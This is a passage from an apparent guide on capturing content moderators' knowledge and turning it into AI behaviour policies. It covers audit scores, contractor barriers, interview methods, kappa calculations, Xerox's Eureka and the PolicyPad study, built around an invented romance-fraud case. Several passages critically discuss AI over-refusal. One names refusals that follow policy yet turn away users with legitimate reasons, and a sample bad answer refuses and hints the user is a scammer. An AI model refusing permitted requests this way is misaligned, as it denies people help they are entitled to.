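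Faster communication would not have solved all of this. Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher who wrote a book on moderation, told BuzzFeed News that Facebook's policies weren't clear even at the top, and that users constantly surprised the moderators applying those policies. In the McCain case, policy writers apparently had no definition to pass down until moderators found that one was missing. The moderators' confusion was useful information about the rule, but it took months to lead to a change.

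The claims about unanswered questions rest on moderators' accounts, and Cognizant did not comment. Facebook said it was committed to communicating its rules efficiently. It had recently given outside moderators a new way to suggest policy changes, but it was too early to judge the results.

### What practitioners told Blackwell

In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) studied the same problem through six online workshops with 33 practitioners in June and July 2022. They included product, policy and research staff from companies such as Meta and Twitter, as well as academics and people from nonprofits. Nine had been moderators, professionally or as volunteers, but workers at outsourcing companies were largely missing.

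One participant described "the gap between policy and protocol". A policy expresses what a platform considers harmful, but someone has to turn it into steps that a large workforce can follow consistently, and those steps may not match the policy's intent. Moderators are well placed to notice a mismatch because they apply the steps to real posts.

Participants gave several reasons why this knowledge did not reach policy development. Companies kept contractors apart from other staff, and engineers led by product managers built moderation tools with very little input from moderators. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that Facebook's performance reviews rewarded new features. Working with the outsourcing sites was slow, difficult, and seldom properly rewarded.

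Jan Smole, who had worked at Facebook and TikTok, said that communication ran from the top down and that policy staff found it very hard to convince chief executives of anything. A moderator can therefore persuade a policy writer and still not get the rule changed.

Most of the participants worked above or outside the moderation queues, so their accounts are better evidence of why policy staff did not hear from moderators than of what the moderators would have told them.

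These accounts and the Facebook case point to five places where a moderator's observation can be lost, listed below in roughly the order an observation would reach them.

### Quality scores

A moderator's observation can be lost before they tell anyone. Suppose a moderator recognizes a coded threat in a post that the rules allow. If an auditor grades decisions against the written rule, removing the post counts as an error, so the safest choice for the moderator is to leave it up. The audit then records a correct decision, but not the moderator's doubt.

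Moderators told BuzzFeed News that they were under extreme pressure to get high accuracy scores. Smole said in Blackwell's workshops that moderators under pressure to work quickly cut corners to meet their targets. Neither account describes a moderator who lost points for disagreeing with a rule, so it is unclear how often this happens. But workers in other fields adjust their work to whatever their employer measures. Lipsky cites an employment agency that began judging its counselors by how many people they placed in jobs. The counselors then spent more of their effort on people who were easy to place.

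Companies have good reason to check decisions against the rules, since users would otherwise get different treatment from different moderators. But a score for following a rule doesn't measure whether the rule is good. When the actor Burt Reynolds died in September 2018, fans posted his nude centerfold from a 1972 magazine. Moderators followed the written rules when they removed it, because it showed pubic hair and because only his arm covered his genitals, when the rules required an object. By the next day, Facebook had told reporters that the removals were a mistake.

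One sign that knowledge is being lost is a rule with high accuracy scores even though users often win appeals against its decisions. Another is an audit form with no way to record that a moderator followed the rule but thought it was wrong. The same problem can arise at an AI company if raters score answers only against the refusal policy. A refusal that follows the policy would get full marks even if the user had a legitimate reason to ask.

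### Contractor boundaries

A moderator who does speak up may reach only the contractor's managers. In Blackwell's workshops, a data scientist said that the rest of the company saw little of contractors' work and had little empathy for them. The contractor may also have a commercial reason not to tell its client that the client's rules don't work, though none of the sources directly shows a contractor holding back such a complaint.

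Knowledge can be lost even when people work in the same building. An Accenture team in Facebook's Austin offices reviewed decisions by moderators and software for inconsistencies that might mean a policy should change. One member described "a communication bottleneck going both directions".

Visits to the contractor also have limits. Roberts, whose interviews with moderators appear earlier, took part in the workshops and had worked as a researcher at Twitter. She said that moderators did not seem to feel free to speak during site visits, perhaps because of pressure from management. She added that each moderator did such a narrow part of the work that they might not understand what the tool builders were asking.

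A simple check is to ask policy writers when they last discussed a case with the moderator who reviewed it. Another is to count moderators' unanswered questions and note how long each has been open. A low count is not always good news, though, because moderators may stop asking when nobody answers.

### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement normally lets moderators talk to their own managers, but it closes the other routes by which their knowledge might reach a policy writer. If the contractor's managers don't pass a problem on, the moderator can't safely take it to a researcher, a journalist or a moderator at another company.

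Those outside routes matter because policy writers often consult outsiders. Marika Tedroff, a policy manager at TikTok from 2020 to 2022, said in Platformer's *What it's like to make policy at TikTok* that her team gathered views from legal, public policy, public relations and child safety staff, and very often from external experts. She did not list moderators, although they may have had a say through other teams. If they did not, and the external experts could not speak to moderators either, the policy writers had no source for what moderators knew.

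Blackwell calls the industry's agreements stringent but doubts that companies could always enforce them. She first approached only industry participants she already knew, partly to protect them. Seventeen of the 33 participants chose to remain anonymous. Eleven of those 17 were full-time employees of major technology companies at the time, compared with one of the 16 named participants. Contracted moderators probably have even more reason to be cautious than these salaried employees.

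Companies need some secrecy to protect users' privacy and to keep abusers from learning how detection works. If moderators describe even general problems with the rules only anonymously or after they have left, that is a sign that their confidentiality agreement restricts more than these purposes require.

### Summaries that remove context

An observation that gets past these barriers often arrives as a summary, which can lose important distinctions, as the XXXTentacion case shows. Moderators had seen at least two kinds of post, some that mocked a murdered man and some that condemned domestic abuse. Cognizant's leaders reported the posts to Facebook as a trend, and Facebook replied with an exemption for one person, which allowed both kinds. It isn't known exactly what Cognizant wrote, but including a few of the posts, with a note on how they differed, would have made it easier to see that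 the rule needed to protect criticism of abuse without allowing every cruel joke.

Numbers can have the same effect. Tedroff told Platformer that her team sometimes rewrote a policy because moderators were applying it inconsistently. Moderators' experience can influence the rules this way, but measuring inconsistency doesn't reveal its cause. TikTok's advertising policy said that ads must not "focus" on intimate body parts. Moderators might disagree about an ad because the word is vague, because standards of modesty differ between countries, or because some of them had noticed that the ad led to a pornographic site. Each cause needs a different change to the policy.

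A company can look for this problem by tracing a recent rule change back to the moderators who raised the issue. If the file contains totals and category names but no posts or reasons in the moderators' own words, the policy writer was working without context. Another sign is a ruling that settles one case but doesn't help with the next. In June 2019, users shared a photograph of a Salvadoran father and daughter who had drowned while trying to reach the United States. Moderators had to ask whether drowning was a "violent" death, and waited more than a day for guidance.

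### Turnover

Knowledge that has reached the right person can still disappear when that person leaves. Blackwell lists the loss of institutional knowledge among the industry's problems, along with burnout and turnover. A researcher who had worked at Meta told her that many people on some Facebook safety teams stayed no more than a year. Robyn Caplan, who studies platforms, said the companies kept hiring experienced people away from one another. The workshops are good evidence that people leave, but they did not measure what knowledge companies lose as a result.

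Much of this turnover is among salaried staff, so reducing it among moderators alone would not be enough. A moderator might spend months helping a policy writer understand a kind of abuse, then have to start again with the writer's replacement. Layoffs, such as those at Meta and TikTok, can remove both moderators and policy writers at once.

The Reynolds photograph shows how an organization can come to rely on people's memories. Facebook had made an exception to its rules for the photograph. A year later, on the first anniversary of Reynolds's death, the BuzzFeed News reporter posted it on Instagram, which Facebook owns and which had the same rules. Automated software removed it within seconds. The photograph came back after the reporter appealed, and the article credits contracted reviewers who remembered the exception, though they may have looked it up. If they were relying on memory, the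 exception would have been lost once they left.

The clearest sign of this kind of loss is an exception that staff still apply but can't explain. Repeated questions are weaker evidence, because at Cognizant they also came up when an answer had reached only one person. To find out whether an answer was lost or just never shared widely, a company can check whether anyone who knew it still works there and whether anyone wrote it down.

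## Drawing the knowledge out through case interviews and joint drafting

A company that relies on moderators' memories has to get what they know into writing before they leave. Interviewers learn more by asking moderators about a particular case than by asking which rules they follow, because answers about rules tend to repeat the official policy. Moderators who also help with the draft can correct the policy writer's mistakes.

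### Why asking for the rule fails

Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, compared what volunteer moderators said with what they did. The researchers, from Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy ReD Associates, spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members. The participants came from 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky.

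When the researchers asked what made a community healthy, moderators confidently cited civility, staying on topic and respect for the rules, but in all 13 communities they relaxed the written rules at some times or in some places. For example, a Discord server about UFOs banned personal attacks and spamming, but its moderators kept a "conflict-resolution" channel where members called each other names, often for hours. The moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying there. A policy writer who had asked only for the rules would have written a stricter policy than the moderators applied and missed the limits they enforced in that channel.

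The moderators may not have been hiding anything. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, give a reason why experts describe their own decisions badly. Their report for the US Army draws on interviews with experienced fire commanders, who rarely reported considering more than one option at a time. A commander recognized a fire as typical of a kind he had seen before, and so knew what goal to pursue, which signs to watch and what the usual response was. If he had time, he imagined carrying out that response, and he considered another only if he saw that the first would fail.

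One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the usual harness, saw it wouldn't work, rejected a second standard piece of equipment, then settled on a ladder belt. He never compared the three side by side. Klein and MacGregor call this *recognition-primed decision making*.

Moderators who have 15 to 20 seconds for each post probably decide in much the same way, though they work from a screen and seldom see the results. If so, the rule may have played little part in the decision. A moderator asked about the rule can still answer by reciting the policy or working out a plausible reason afterward. Klein and MacGregor warn that "why" questions encourage people to elaborate, which makes them seem to know more about their own thinking than they do.

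Discussing a particular case gives the interviewer something to check the moderator's answer against. In a Reddit community about gender and identity, a user posted a long personal story containing the phrase "I'm a real woman". The phrase could have described the user's own identity or been a jab at trans women. The moderator looked at the user's other activity, found that they took part in anti-trans communities, and removed the comment under the rule against discrimination. The moderator could only have named that rule if asked for one, but by going through the case, Abonizio and colleagues learned how the moderator had decided that it applied.

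### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the *critical decision method* in the 1980s to interview fire commanders. Klein's website describes it as going through a past incident several times, with a different set of questions each time.

The method works best with incidents that are unusual but not completely new. In routine cases, experts use their knowledge so automatically that they have trouble describing it. In completely new cases, they are beginners, so an interviewer learns how well they reason but little about their field. Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents between the two, in which a less experienced person might well have failed. They also looked for mistakes, which show how experts use what they know.

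In an invented example of how the steps would work, a reviewer at an AI company flagged an account whose owner was using a chatbot to write affectionate messages to someone they had met online. She suspected a romance scam, in which a fraudster pretends to love someone to get money, although no message had mentioned money.

The interviewer first chooses the incident. Klein and MacGregor preferred incidents from the previous three months, though they found that commanders remembered critical ones well even after a year. A moderator who handles more than a thousand items in a shift can't be expected to remember a case that well, so the company has to save it, along with everything that was on the moderator's screen.

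The reviewer then tells the whole story without interruption. Klein and MacGregor found that letting commanders do this established the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator and made the commanders more cooperative.

Next, the two of them build a timeline. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends including both the events and what the person thought and perceived as they happened. In the example, the user asked on Monday for a warm first message. On Wednesday he wanted the sender to be an engineer on an oil rig, and on Friday he wanted a kind excuse for never making a video call. That request made the reviewer curious, so she opened another of the user's conversations and found the sender was now an army surgeon. From memory, she might have said only that "the stories didn't match", but the timeline shows that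 she was suspicious before she found the mismatch.

The interviewer then marks the decision points, which are moments when the reviewer could have done something else. This case has two. She could have closed it on Friday without opening the second conversation, and after reading that conversation she had to choose what to do about the account.

In the last sweep, the interviewer asks prepared questions, or *probes*, at each decision point. The probes below follow types that Klein and MacGregor used, but the answers are invented.

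| Probe | Question | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What did you notice first? | He wanted an excuse that would work every time, not one for a single missed call. |
| Earlier cases | Did it remind you of anything? | Yes, an account that made the same request and asked for money a week later. |
| Options | What else could you have done? | Closed it. No single message broke a rule. |
| Missing information | What did you want to know? | Whether he was writing to more than one person. |
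| Hypothetical | What if he had been an engineer in both conversations? | I'd have left the account alone and checked it again in a week. |
| Less experienced colleague | What would a new reviewer have missed? | The second conversation. They'd have had no reason to open it. |

The answer to the hypothetical question is probably the most useful to a policy writer. The excuse made the reviewer look further, but the change of profession decided the matter. A policy telling the model to refuse anyone who wants an excuse to avoid video calls would turn away shy people and people with bad internet connections. The interviewer should also ask which harmless explanations would fit all the evidence, such as a novelist writing letters for two characters. For each one, the interviewer should ask what the reviewer would need to see to be convinced.

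The answers still need checking. Klein and MacGregor found it especially hard to get people to identify the cues behind fast, recognition-based decisions, and their analysis of decision points was largely inference. People remember vivid and recent events more easily, so a moderator may choose a shocking case over a more instructive one. A list of probes can also make an incomplete account seem complete.

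The method has still produced usable results in fields where people rely on small signs. Klein's team interviewed paramedics about how they recognized heart attack victims, in some cases before the standard symptoms appeared. The team listed the cues, and the list became the basis for a training video.

Abonizio and colleagues used an exercise similar to a critical decision interview, the "Intervention Play-by-Play", in which a moderator walked them through one enforcement decision. The researchers also observed moderator-only chats, had moderators map how they had learned the work, and compared each community's official rules with what its moderators did.

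These other exercises matter because moderators often decide together, and one person's account can leave out the discussion. Two moderators with the same evidence sometimes reached different conclusions depending on their standing in the community. It therefore helps to interview more than one moderator about the same case, separately.

### Choosing which cases to discuss

These interviews are slow, so a company can use them for only a small share of its cases. Cases on which moderators disagree are a good place to start, because disagreement often means that the rule is unclear or that one moderator noticed something the other missed.

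In a hypothetical example, two moderators separately rate the same 200 items. Each marks 80 as violations and 120 as allowed, and they agree on 170, or 85%.

They would have agreed on some of those items by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this. If each moderator had marked 40% of the items as violations at random, both would have marked the same item as a violation 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and as allowed 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and

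kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 0 means the moderators agreed no more often than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means they always agreed. These two moderators' agreement was about 69% of the way from chance to perfect. The figure doesn't show which of them was right when they disagreed.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If each moderator had marked only 20 items as violations and they had still agreed on 170, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa only about 0.17. A manager who compares a team whose queue is full of spam with one whose queue rarely contains abuse could wrongly conclude that the second team is careless.

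The interviews start from the 30 disputed items. Both moderators marked the same number of violations, so each marked 15 items that the other allowed. Neither is stricter overall, which suggests that they interpret particular kinds of post differently or that some of their decisions were slips. A second, untimed rating would remove many of the slips. The interviewer can then group the remaining items by shared features, such as a particular slur or a missing account history, and begin with the largest group. Neither moderator should learn how the other decided until after the interview.

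Kappa also counts it as agreement when two moderators make the same mistake, or when both correctly apply a rule they think is wrong. The interview set should therefore also include some items the moderators agreed on, especially decisions that users successfully appealed and decisions where a moderator followed the rules reluctantly.

### What Xerox gained and lost by writing its technicians' stories down

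Xerox tried to turn field workers' knowledge into a shared document decades before AI companies had model behavior policies. The anthropologist Julian Orr studied the company's photocopier technicians in the 1980s and published *Talking About Machines* in 1996. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells the study at length.

Xerox's engineers and managers wrote the repair manuals without the technicians. Much of a manual consisted of decision trees that told the technician which test to run and which part to replace, without explaining why. New faults kept appearing after the engineers had written the trees, so the trees could not cover every fault. The technicians solved the new ones by talking to each other, often over meals, and telling what Orr calls "war stories" about earlier repairs.

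One of these stories was about a new circuit board. A short circuit in a part called a dicorotron used to burn out the old board. The new board survived, but the machine crashed and displayed an error code that could have many causes. The manual's advice for that code did not mention dicorotrons. If the machine crashed often enough, it sometimes displayed a second code, and the manual's advice for that code led to the faulty part. The technician who told the story had spent four hours with a colleague finding this out. A tip to check the dicorotrons would have been enough to fix this fault, but the story also taught listeners to distrust the first code and wait for the second.

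Xerox researchers later built Eureka, a database of repair tips. According to *Communal knowledge sharing* (Whalen and Bobrow, 2011), it began as an artificial intelligence program that would run on technicians' laptops and diagnose faults. When the researchers watched technicians at work, they saw that the technicians needed help with problems that had no standard solution, rather than with problems already in the manual. When there was no standard solution, technicians often invented their own.

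In Xerox's Eureka system, technicians wrote up problems with their causes and solutions, and other experts checked these tips. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) compares the published accounts of the project. Technicians contributed out of professional pride rather than for money. The system first took hold in the French division, because managers in the United States did not believe that technicians knew anything worth recording. In Canada, technicians passed early copies to each other on floppy disks. When senior managers finally accepted Eureka, they were in such a hurry to introduce it everywhere that they cut short the technicians' part in designing it.

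Cox accepts that Eureka worked and saved Xerox money, but objects that the database held only part of what Orr had described. Technicians told their stories aloud and worked them out together, and the stories were about customers as well as machines. Customers' misuse caused about half of the problems, so technicians said they had to "fix the customer". Eureka's tips were strictly technical and left out the history of a particular machine in a particular office. Orr's own solution was to give technicians radios so they could keep talking while they worked apart.

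Moderators' knowledge would be harder to put into such a database. A technician can test a tip by seeing whether the copier works, but a moderator may never learn whether an account belonged to a fraudster. Fraudsters also change their behavior to avoid bans, so tips about them can go out of date.

A useful entry about the romance scam should therefore include not only the problem, cause and solution but also the conversations themselves, the detail that would have changed the reviewer's decision, a similar-looking case that the model should help with, and the date. It should also name someone to ask, because a colleague with a new variant will have questions that the entry doesn't answer. The database can't replace conversation among moderators, which is one reason to hold regular meetings about difficult cases.

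### How OpenAI drafted rules with clinicians

The most detailed published account of outside experts drafting rules for an AI model is *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which concerns clinicians rather than moderators. Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed 19 online workshops that OpenAI organized with them and a few other outside researchers from January to April 2024. The nine participants were experts in clinical mental health working in the United States, eight with doctorates in clinical psychology and one with a master's degree. The workshops lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and not everyone attended each one.

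In the earlier weeks, the clinicians mostly sorted examples of what people might ask a chatbot about their mental health. They discussed what to call each category, when to merge categories and which examples belonged in each. Later they drafted rules for the model, reviewed them in a shared spreadsheet, combined similar ones and voted.

Much of what the clinicians contributed came from reading examples. After reading one in which a user mentioned dark thoughts, a clinician said the model should ask how severe the thoughts were, how long the user had had them, and what support the user had. Another suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten. A third wanted the model to ask what the user could afford before recommending a therapist. One clinician said that seeing the same mistake repeatedly was a sign the group needed a rule.

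The feedback was slow, however, because the clinicians had no model that followed their draft. They wrote a rule against minimizing a user's feelings but couldn't see how a model would apply it. One of them worried that a sensible rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize." The clinicians could have experimented with public chatbots during the workshops, but Feng and colleagues did not see anyone do so.

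The clinicians also spent a lot of time arguing over category names and polishing sample answers, although a professional writer or a language model could have done that afterward. The facilitators agreed that the wording could wait, as long as the draft contained enough of the clinicians' reasoning. Moderators could easily fall into the same habit, especially if they have spent years applying rules in which one word decides a case.

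### PolicyPad and its evaluation

Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad to shorten the wait. The group writes the policy in a shared document, similar to Google Docs, and each person has a private panel beside it to see how a model with the policy in its instructions answers a sample conversation. After changing the policy, a participant can generate the answer again or continue the conversation to see whether the model goes wrong later. Participants can also keep text in a separate block, which the model ignores, until the group agrees on it.

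The group can also start by opening a conversation together and editing the model's reply until they like it. A second model then compares the two versions and suggests a policy statement that would produce a reply closer to the edited one. Moderators might find this easier than writing rules, because correcting a particular reply is closer to their ordinary work.

The researchers tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental health experts had attended the OpenAI workshops. Each group had 25 minutes to write part of a policy in PolicyPad and 25 minutes to write a different part in a simpler version, and the order varied between groups. The simpler version had the same editor and model but no built-in sample conversations, no tool for editing answers and no checklist of the qualities of a good policy.

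The main measure was novelty, meaning whether a statement added something to OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's constitution and a set of principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. Of the statements groups wrote in PolicyPad, 51.9% (40) were novel, compared with 18.2% (10) of those they wrote in the simpler version. These figures imply that the groups also wrote more statements overall with PolicyPad, about 77 compared with 55.

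Several of the new statements were about when the model should stop and send the user to a person. One legal group wanted the model to answer questions about what a user can do, but to let a lawyer answer questions about what the user should do. Another wanted the model to ask where the user lives before giving a full answer, since the law varies by location. A mental health group wrote that in a crisis the model should give the hotline details with very little other text.

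Novelty was partly a matter of opinion. A language model first compared each statement with the existing policies under three prompts, and only statements that passed all three went to two members of the research team. Their initial agreement had a kappa of only 0.41, mostly because they understood "novel" differently. They discussed their disagreements and counted the two statements they still disagreed on as not novel.

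New statements can also be bad. After the sessions, experts from other groups rated how important the policies' content was and how much they agreed with it. The typical rating was 4 out of 5 for both versions, with no significant difference. Participants saw the model's answers improve as they edited, but the evaluation did not test the finished policies on unseen conversations.

It is also hard to tell which feature made the difference. PolicyPad gave each group five full sample conversations, while participants using the simpler version could ask for a separate document with only the first message of each. The extra case material alone might explain much of the result, which would support using cases but not necessarily the software. Participants also accepted every policy statement the second model suggested. One said the suggestions were useful even when they weren't quite right, because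 they prompted other ideas. A language model may therefore have contributed a good deal to some of the novel statements.

Feng and colleagues also noticed that participants rarely challenged each other, perhaps out of politeness toward new colleagues. Yet the groups differed on important questions, such as whether a model should ever imitate a human professional. A group that avoids arguments can produce a draft that looks finished but leaves such a question open, even though the model will have to behave one way or the other. Here too, participants should write down their own answers before they talk.

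### Whether drafters should need a degree

PolicyPad required participants to have at least two years of experience working with clients and an advanced degree, finished or in progress. The degree requirement would exclude many moderators, including some with years of experience. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an expert is narrow and that people dispute who counts as one.

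There were good reasons for recruiting trained professionals in mental health and law. Clinicians learn established methods, and the groups drew on them. Several groups discussed *motivational interviewing*, in which a therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two groups proposed parts of it for the model but advised against using it in high-risk situations. Professional training also gave the participants a common vocabulary, and a company can more easily defend a rule about suicide if qualified clinicians wrote it.

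The same training may leave gaps that nobody in the group notices. A therapist mostly meets people who want help and have some reason to be honest. A reviewer of flagged conversations also sees people who invent a diagnosis to get dangerous information, or who ask for advice on a partner's distress in order to control the partner. Clinicians could write rules that work well for people who are suffering but overlook those who are pretending. Feng and colleagues suspect that shared training is one reason the experts rated each other's policies so highly.

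Seniority isn't a reliable substitute for a degree as a sign of skill. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service don't always match performance, that the most skilled people may be too busy for interviews, and that some of the best dislike talking about their work. A company could instead give candidates a few past cases with known outcomes, then invite those who judge them well and can say what they noticed. It could also ask moderators who they go to for help with a difficult post.

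For a subject such as self-harm, the best group would probably include clinicians and moderators. The moderators could supply the cases and point out how people might misuse an answer, while the clinicians judge what would help a person at risk. Someone would have to make sure the moderators are heard, since people with doctorates may dominate the discussion without meaning to. No published study has tried PolicyPad with frontline moderators, so it is unknown whether they would produce equally novel statements.

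### Conditions for candor

Moderators have reasons to be careful about what they tell a company. Many of the moderators Abonizio and colleagues approached were uncomfortable about being linked to AI research and worried about how the researchers would portray their communities. The researchers won their trust by joining the communities' chats and being open about their work, which took a long time by commercial standards.

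They later invited nine moderators to a two-day workshop with Jigsaw's engineers and product managers. The moderators spent the first day talking about their hopes and fears, and helped with a design only on the second. The organizers asked what was hard about the work and who or what helped. They avoided asking what AI should do, because moderators had answered that question by suggesting small improvements to existing filters. Several moderators then independently sketched a summary of a user's history, because they already looked for that information in several places.

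Payment is the simplest condition to meet. Participants in PolicyPad's evaluation received $150 for 90 minutes, or $100 an hour, far more than most contracted moderators earn. A company that interviews its own moderators should count the interview as working time and lower their targets for the day. Otherwise, a moderator who spends an hour explaining a difficult case will have to rush through the next few hundred posts.

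Interviews can also harm moderators by making them look at disturbing material again. The critical decision method increases this risk because the incidents people remember best are often the worst. The moderator should be able to choose the case and refuse to discuss others. Many questions need only a written description or a blurred still, and the interviewer can read the file beforehand instead of asking for details. At the Jigsaw workshop, moderators asked for warnings on flagged material to reduce the emotional burden of reviewing it.

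Most people whose posts and conversations appear in the interviews will never know it, but they still have an interest in privacy. Feng and colleagues suggest that companies with access to chatbot logs use versions that protect users' privacy. They had no logs for their own study, so they wrote conversations based on existing collections of realistic questions. But removing details can destroy the evidence. In the romance scam example, the reviewer noticed that the sender's profession had changed. An editor who deleted both professions would leave two ordinary love letters. The editor should instead replace each detail with a similar one, for example by making the sender a pilot in one conversation and a geologist in the other. The editor should then ask the reviewer whether the case still looks suspicious for the same reason.

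Moderators also need to know that criticizing a rule won't count against them. The critical decision method includes questions about mistakes, and a moderator who expects an auditor to read the answers won't admit to any. The interviewer should not work for the team that scores moderators, and the company should promise not to change past scores because of anything said in an interview. With outsourced moderators, the client has to put that promise in its contract with the outsourcing company, whose managers do the scoring.

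Orr took a similar precaution at Xerox. According to Cox, he gave radios to the technicians and not to their managers, so that the managers could not use them for surveillance. He still lost control of the project. Orr later described how managers who had made the radios a goal could come to see cutting technicians' jobs as a way to pay for them.

Moderators have a similar reason to worry, because a good enough model behavior policy or classifier could reduce the need for them. Feng and colleagues raise the same problem for therapists and suggest that experts who help write a policy can use it to limit how far the model imitates them. Moderators on short contracts have much less power to insist on such limits. A company can at least tell them before the interview what it will do with their answers, including whether it plans to automate the queue they work on.

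## Turning moderators' cases into rules, reasons and examples for a model

After the interviews, a policy writer has a set of cases and the moderators' explanations of them. Most of the cases ended in a decision about a post or an account. A model's behavior policy governs what the model writes, so the policy writer can't simply copy a removal rule into a refusal policy.

### Judging a post and shaping an answer

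A moderator judges a finished post and can sometimes see who wrote it, how people replied and what else the account has done. A model receives a request before anyone has used the answer. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. The model rarely has information about what the user intends, what they will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

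OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version in 2024, gives the example of a security company that may want phishing emails to train detection software and a scammer who may want the same emails to send to victims. The two requests could be identical. A moderator who finds that an account has already sent such an email to a thousand strangers doesn't have to guess what the email was for.

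However, a model has more ways to respond than a moderator does. A moderator usually leaves a post up, removes it, limits its reach or escalates it. A model can explain how phishing works without writing a usable email, ask what the emails are for, or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. A scammer can lie in reply, but asking lets an honest user supply the missing context.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a developer can't take back a message that a fraudster has already copied.

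### What carries over from enforcement guidelines

According to TSPA's *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, enforcement guidelines tell moderators how to identify a violation and what action to take, with supporting information such as slur lists and regional advice. In TSPA's example, a video shows harmless poppies, but its title might promise instructions for making opium, the uploader's name might be "Natural Opium 4 U", or pornography might appear 42 minutes in. The guidelines explain which of these elements count, how much weight to give each, and which to check first.

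A policy writer can reuse some of this advice, since a model also has to weigh several elements of a request together. The instructions about which action to take mostly don't transfer. In one of TSPA's sample tables, moderators disable a user's profile if more than 30% of its recent posts violate policy, but a model in a single conversation can't calculate that percentage. The guidelines also wouldn't help a model answer a gardener who asks whether the poppies in their yard are legal.

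How moderators record their decisions also affects how much a policy writer can reuse. In what TSPA calls a "decision first" tree, the moderator starts by choosing an action, such as "delete". In an "information first" tree, the moderator only labels what the post contains, and software chooses the action. Labeling takes longer but can make enforcement more precise.

It also leaves a more useful record. A note that "the sender's profession changed between conversations" gives a policy writer a warning sign that a model might also be able to see, whereas "deleted for fraud" gives almost no guidance on how a model should answer.

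### OpenAI's criteria for specification text

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists for writing model specifications. But a policy writer can start from the criteria OpenAI published for its own spec.

OpenAI wants its Model Spec to be precise enough to expose disagreements. For example, "Be honest" doesn't tell a model what to do when honesty conflicts with warmth, so the Spec names that conflict and rules out white lies that could amount to flattery. Rules should also be substantive enough that a reader can take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking them. A company can check this by asking two people who were not at the interviews to try it with a draft.

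Examples should deal with hard conflicts and leave out unnecessary complexity. Simplifying moderators' cases could remove important details, because moderators often recognize abuse by an odd detail. If the interviewer asked what would have changed the moderator's decision, the policy writer knows which details to keep.

### One romance-fraud case in five forms

The invented case from the interviews shows how the available forms differ. A user asked a chatbot for affectionate messages to someone he had met online, then for a reusable excuse for avoiding video calls. The reviewer opened another of his conversations and found that the sender had a different profession there. Similar requests could come from harmless users, such as a shy person, someone with a bad internet connection, or a novelist writing letters for two characters. Someone who has received such messages and wants to know whether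 they are a scam may also use many of the same words.

**A firm rule** might read, "Do not help a user get money from someone they are deceiving about who they are." This is clear, but the model will rarely have the facts to apply it, because fraudsters don't tell it about the deception and may not mention money for weeks. A rule against writing excuses to avoid video calls would be easy to apply but, as the interview showed, too broad. Firm rules work best when the model can decide the case from facts visible in the conversation.

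The policy writer also has to decide whether to make this a hard rule or a default that developers can change. A company that trains bank staff might need a model to play a romance scammer, and its instructions could allow this only if the policy writer had chosen a default.

**A list of factors**, which OpenAI calls a decision rubric, suits cases in which no single fact is decisive. Several signs would increase concern here:

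- the sender's identity changes from one recipient to another;
- the user wants a lasting reason never to be seen;
- the messages start to involve money, gifts or secrecy.

Concern would fall if the sender's story stayed the same, the user was willing to talk by phone, or the letters were clearly part of a novel.

The list also has to include how much weight each sign carries, or two readers could use it to justify opposite answers. In this case, avoiding video calls should never be enough by itself. A changing identity should count for much more, and a request for money under a false identity should be enough. A claim that the letters are fiction should count for less if the user keeps asking for replies to messages that a real person seems to have sent.

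**A stated reason** explains what the rule is for: "Romance fraud depends on keeping someone from finding out who they are talking to. Help users express affection, but do not help them stop another person from checking a false identity." If fraudsters stop asking for excuses to avoid video calls and start asking how to explain a failed background check, the list of factors might not cover the new requests, but the reason still does.

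The reason also needs a limit. Someone afraid of a stalker may have to hide their name or address from people they meet online. The policy could add that the concern is winning trust with a false identity, and that keeping personal details private is fine.

**A paired example** gives a good and a bad answer to the same request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, while the bad one tells the user to justify the company ethically first.

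For romance fraud, the request could come from a user who gets nervous on camera and wants to put off a video call with someone they like. A good answer would help them say so honestly and perhaps suggest a phone call. One bad answer would refuse and hint that the user is a scammer. Another would make up an excuse about a broken camera and offer more excuses for next week. Including both bad answers shows the model that it can be too strict or too helpful.

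The policy writer can then change one detail. Suppose the user had asked earlier in the same conversation to be described as an engineer in messages to one person and as a surgeon in messages to another. The model should now decline to write the excuse and explain why, or ask whether the messages are fiction if that seems plausible. A reader who compares the two cases can see that the change in identity matters more than the wish to avoid a call.

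**A classifier policy** defines a label, while other documents cover how the model should respond. Under such a policy, a classifier might flag a conversation as possible romance fraud if the user writes to a real person under changing identities, or repeatedly asks for excuses to avoid contact and also mentions money. The label should exclude fiction, ordinary dating advice and questions from people who think they are being scammed. If a flag only leads to human review, the definition can be somewhat broader than the refusal policy, because the reviewer can still find that the user did nothing wrong.

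The classifier may also have information that the model lacks. The deciding detail in the reviewer's case, the changed profession, was in another conversation. A classifier that reads several conversations from the same account can use that detail, but a model that sees only the current one can't, however well the policy writer describes it.

The reviewer's observations therefore belong in different places:

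| What the reviewer knows | Can the model see it in one conversation? | Where to write it |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants an excuse that will always work | Yes | Factor in the refusal policy |
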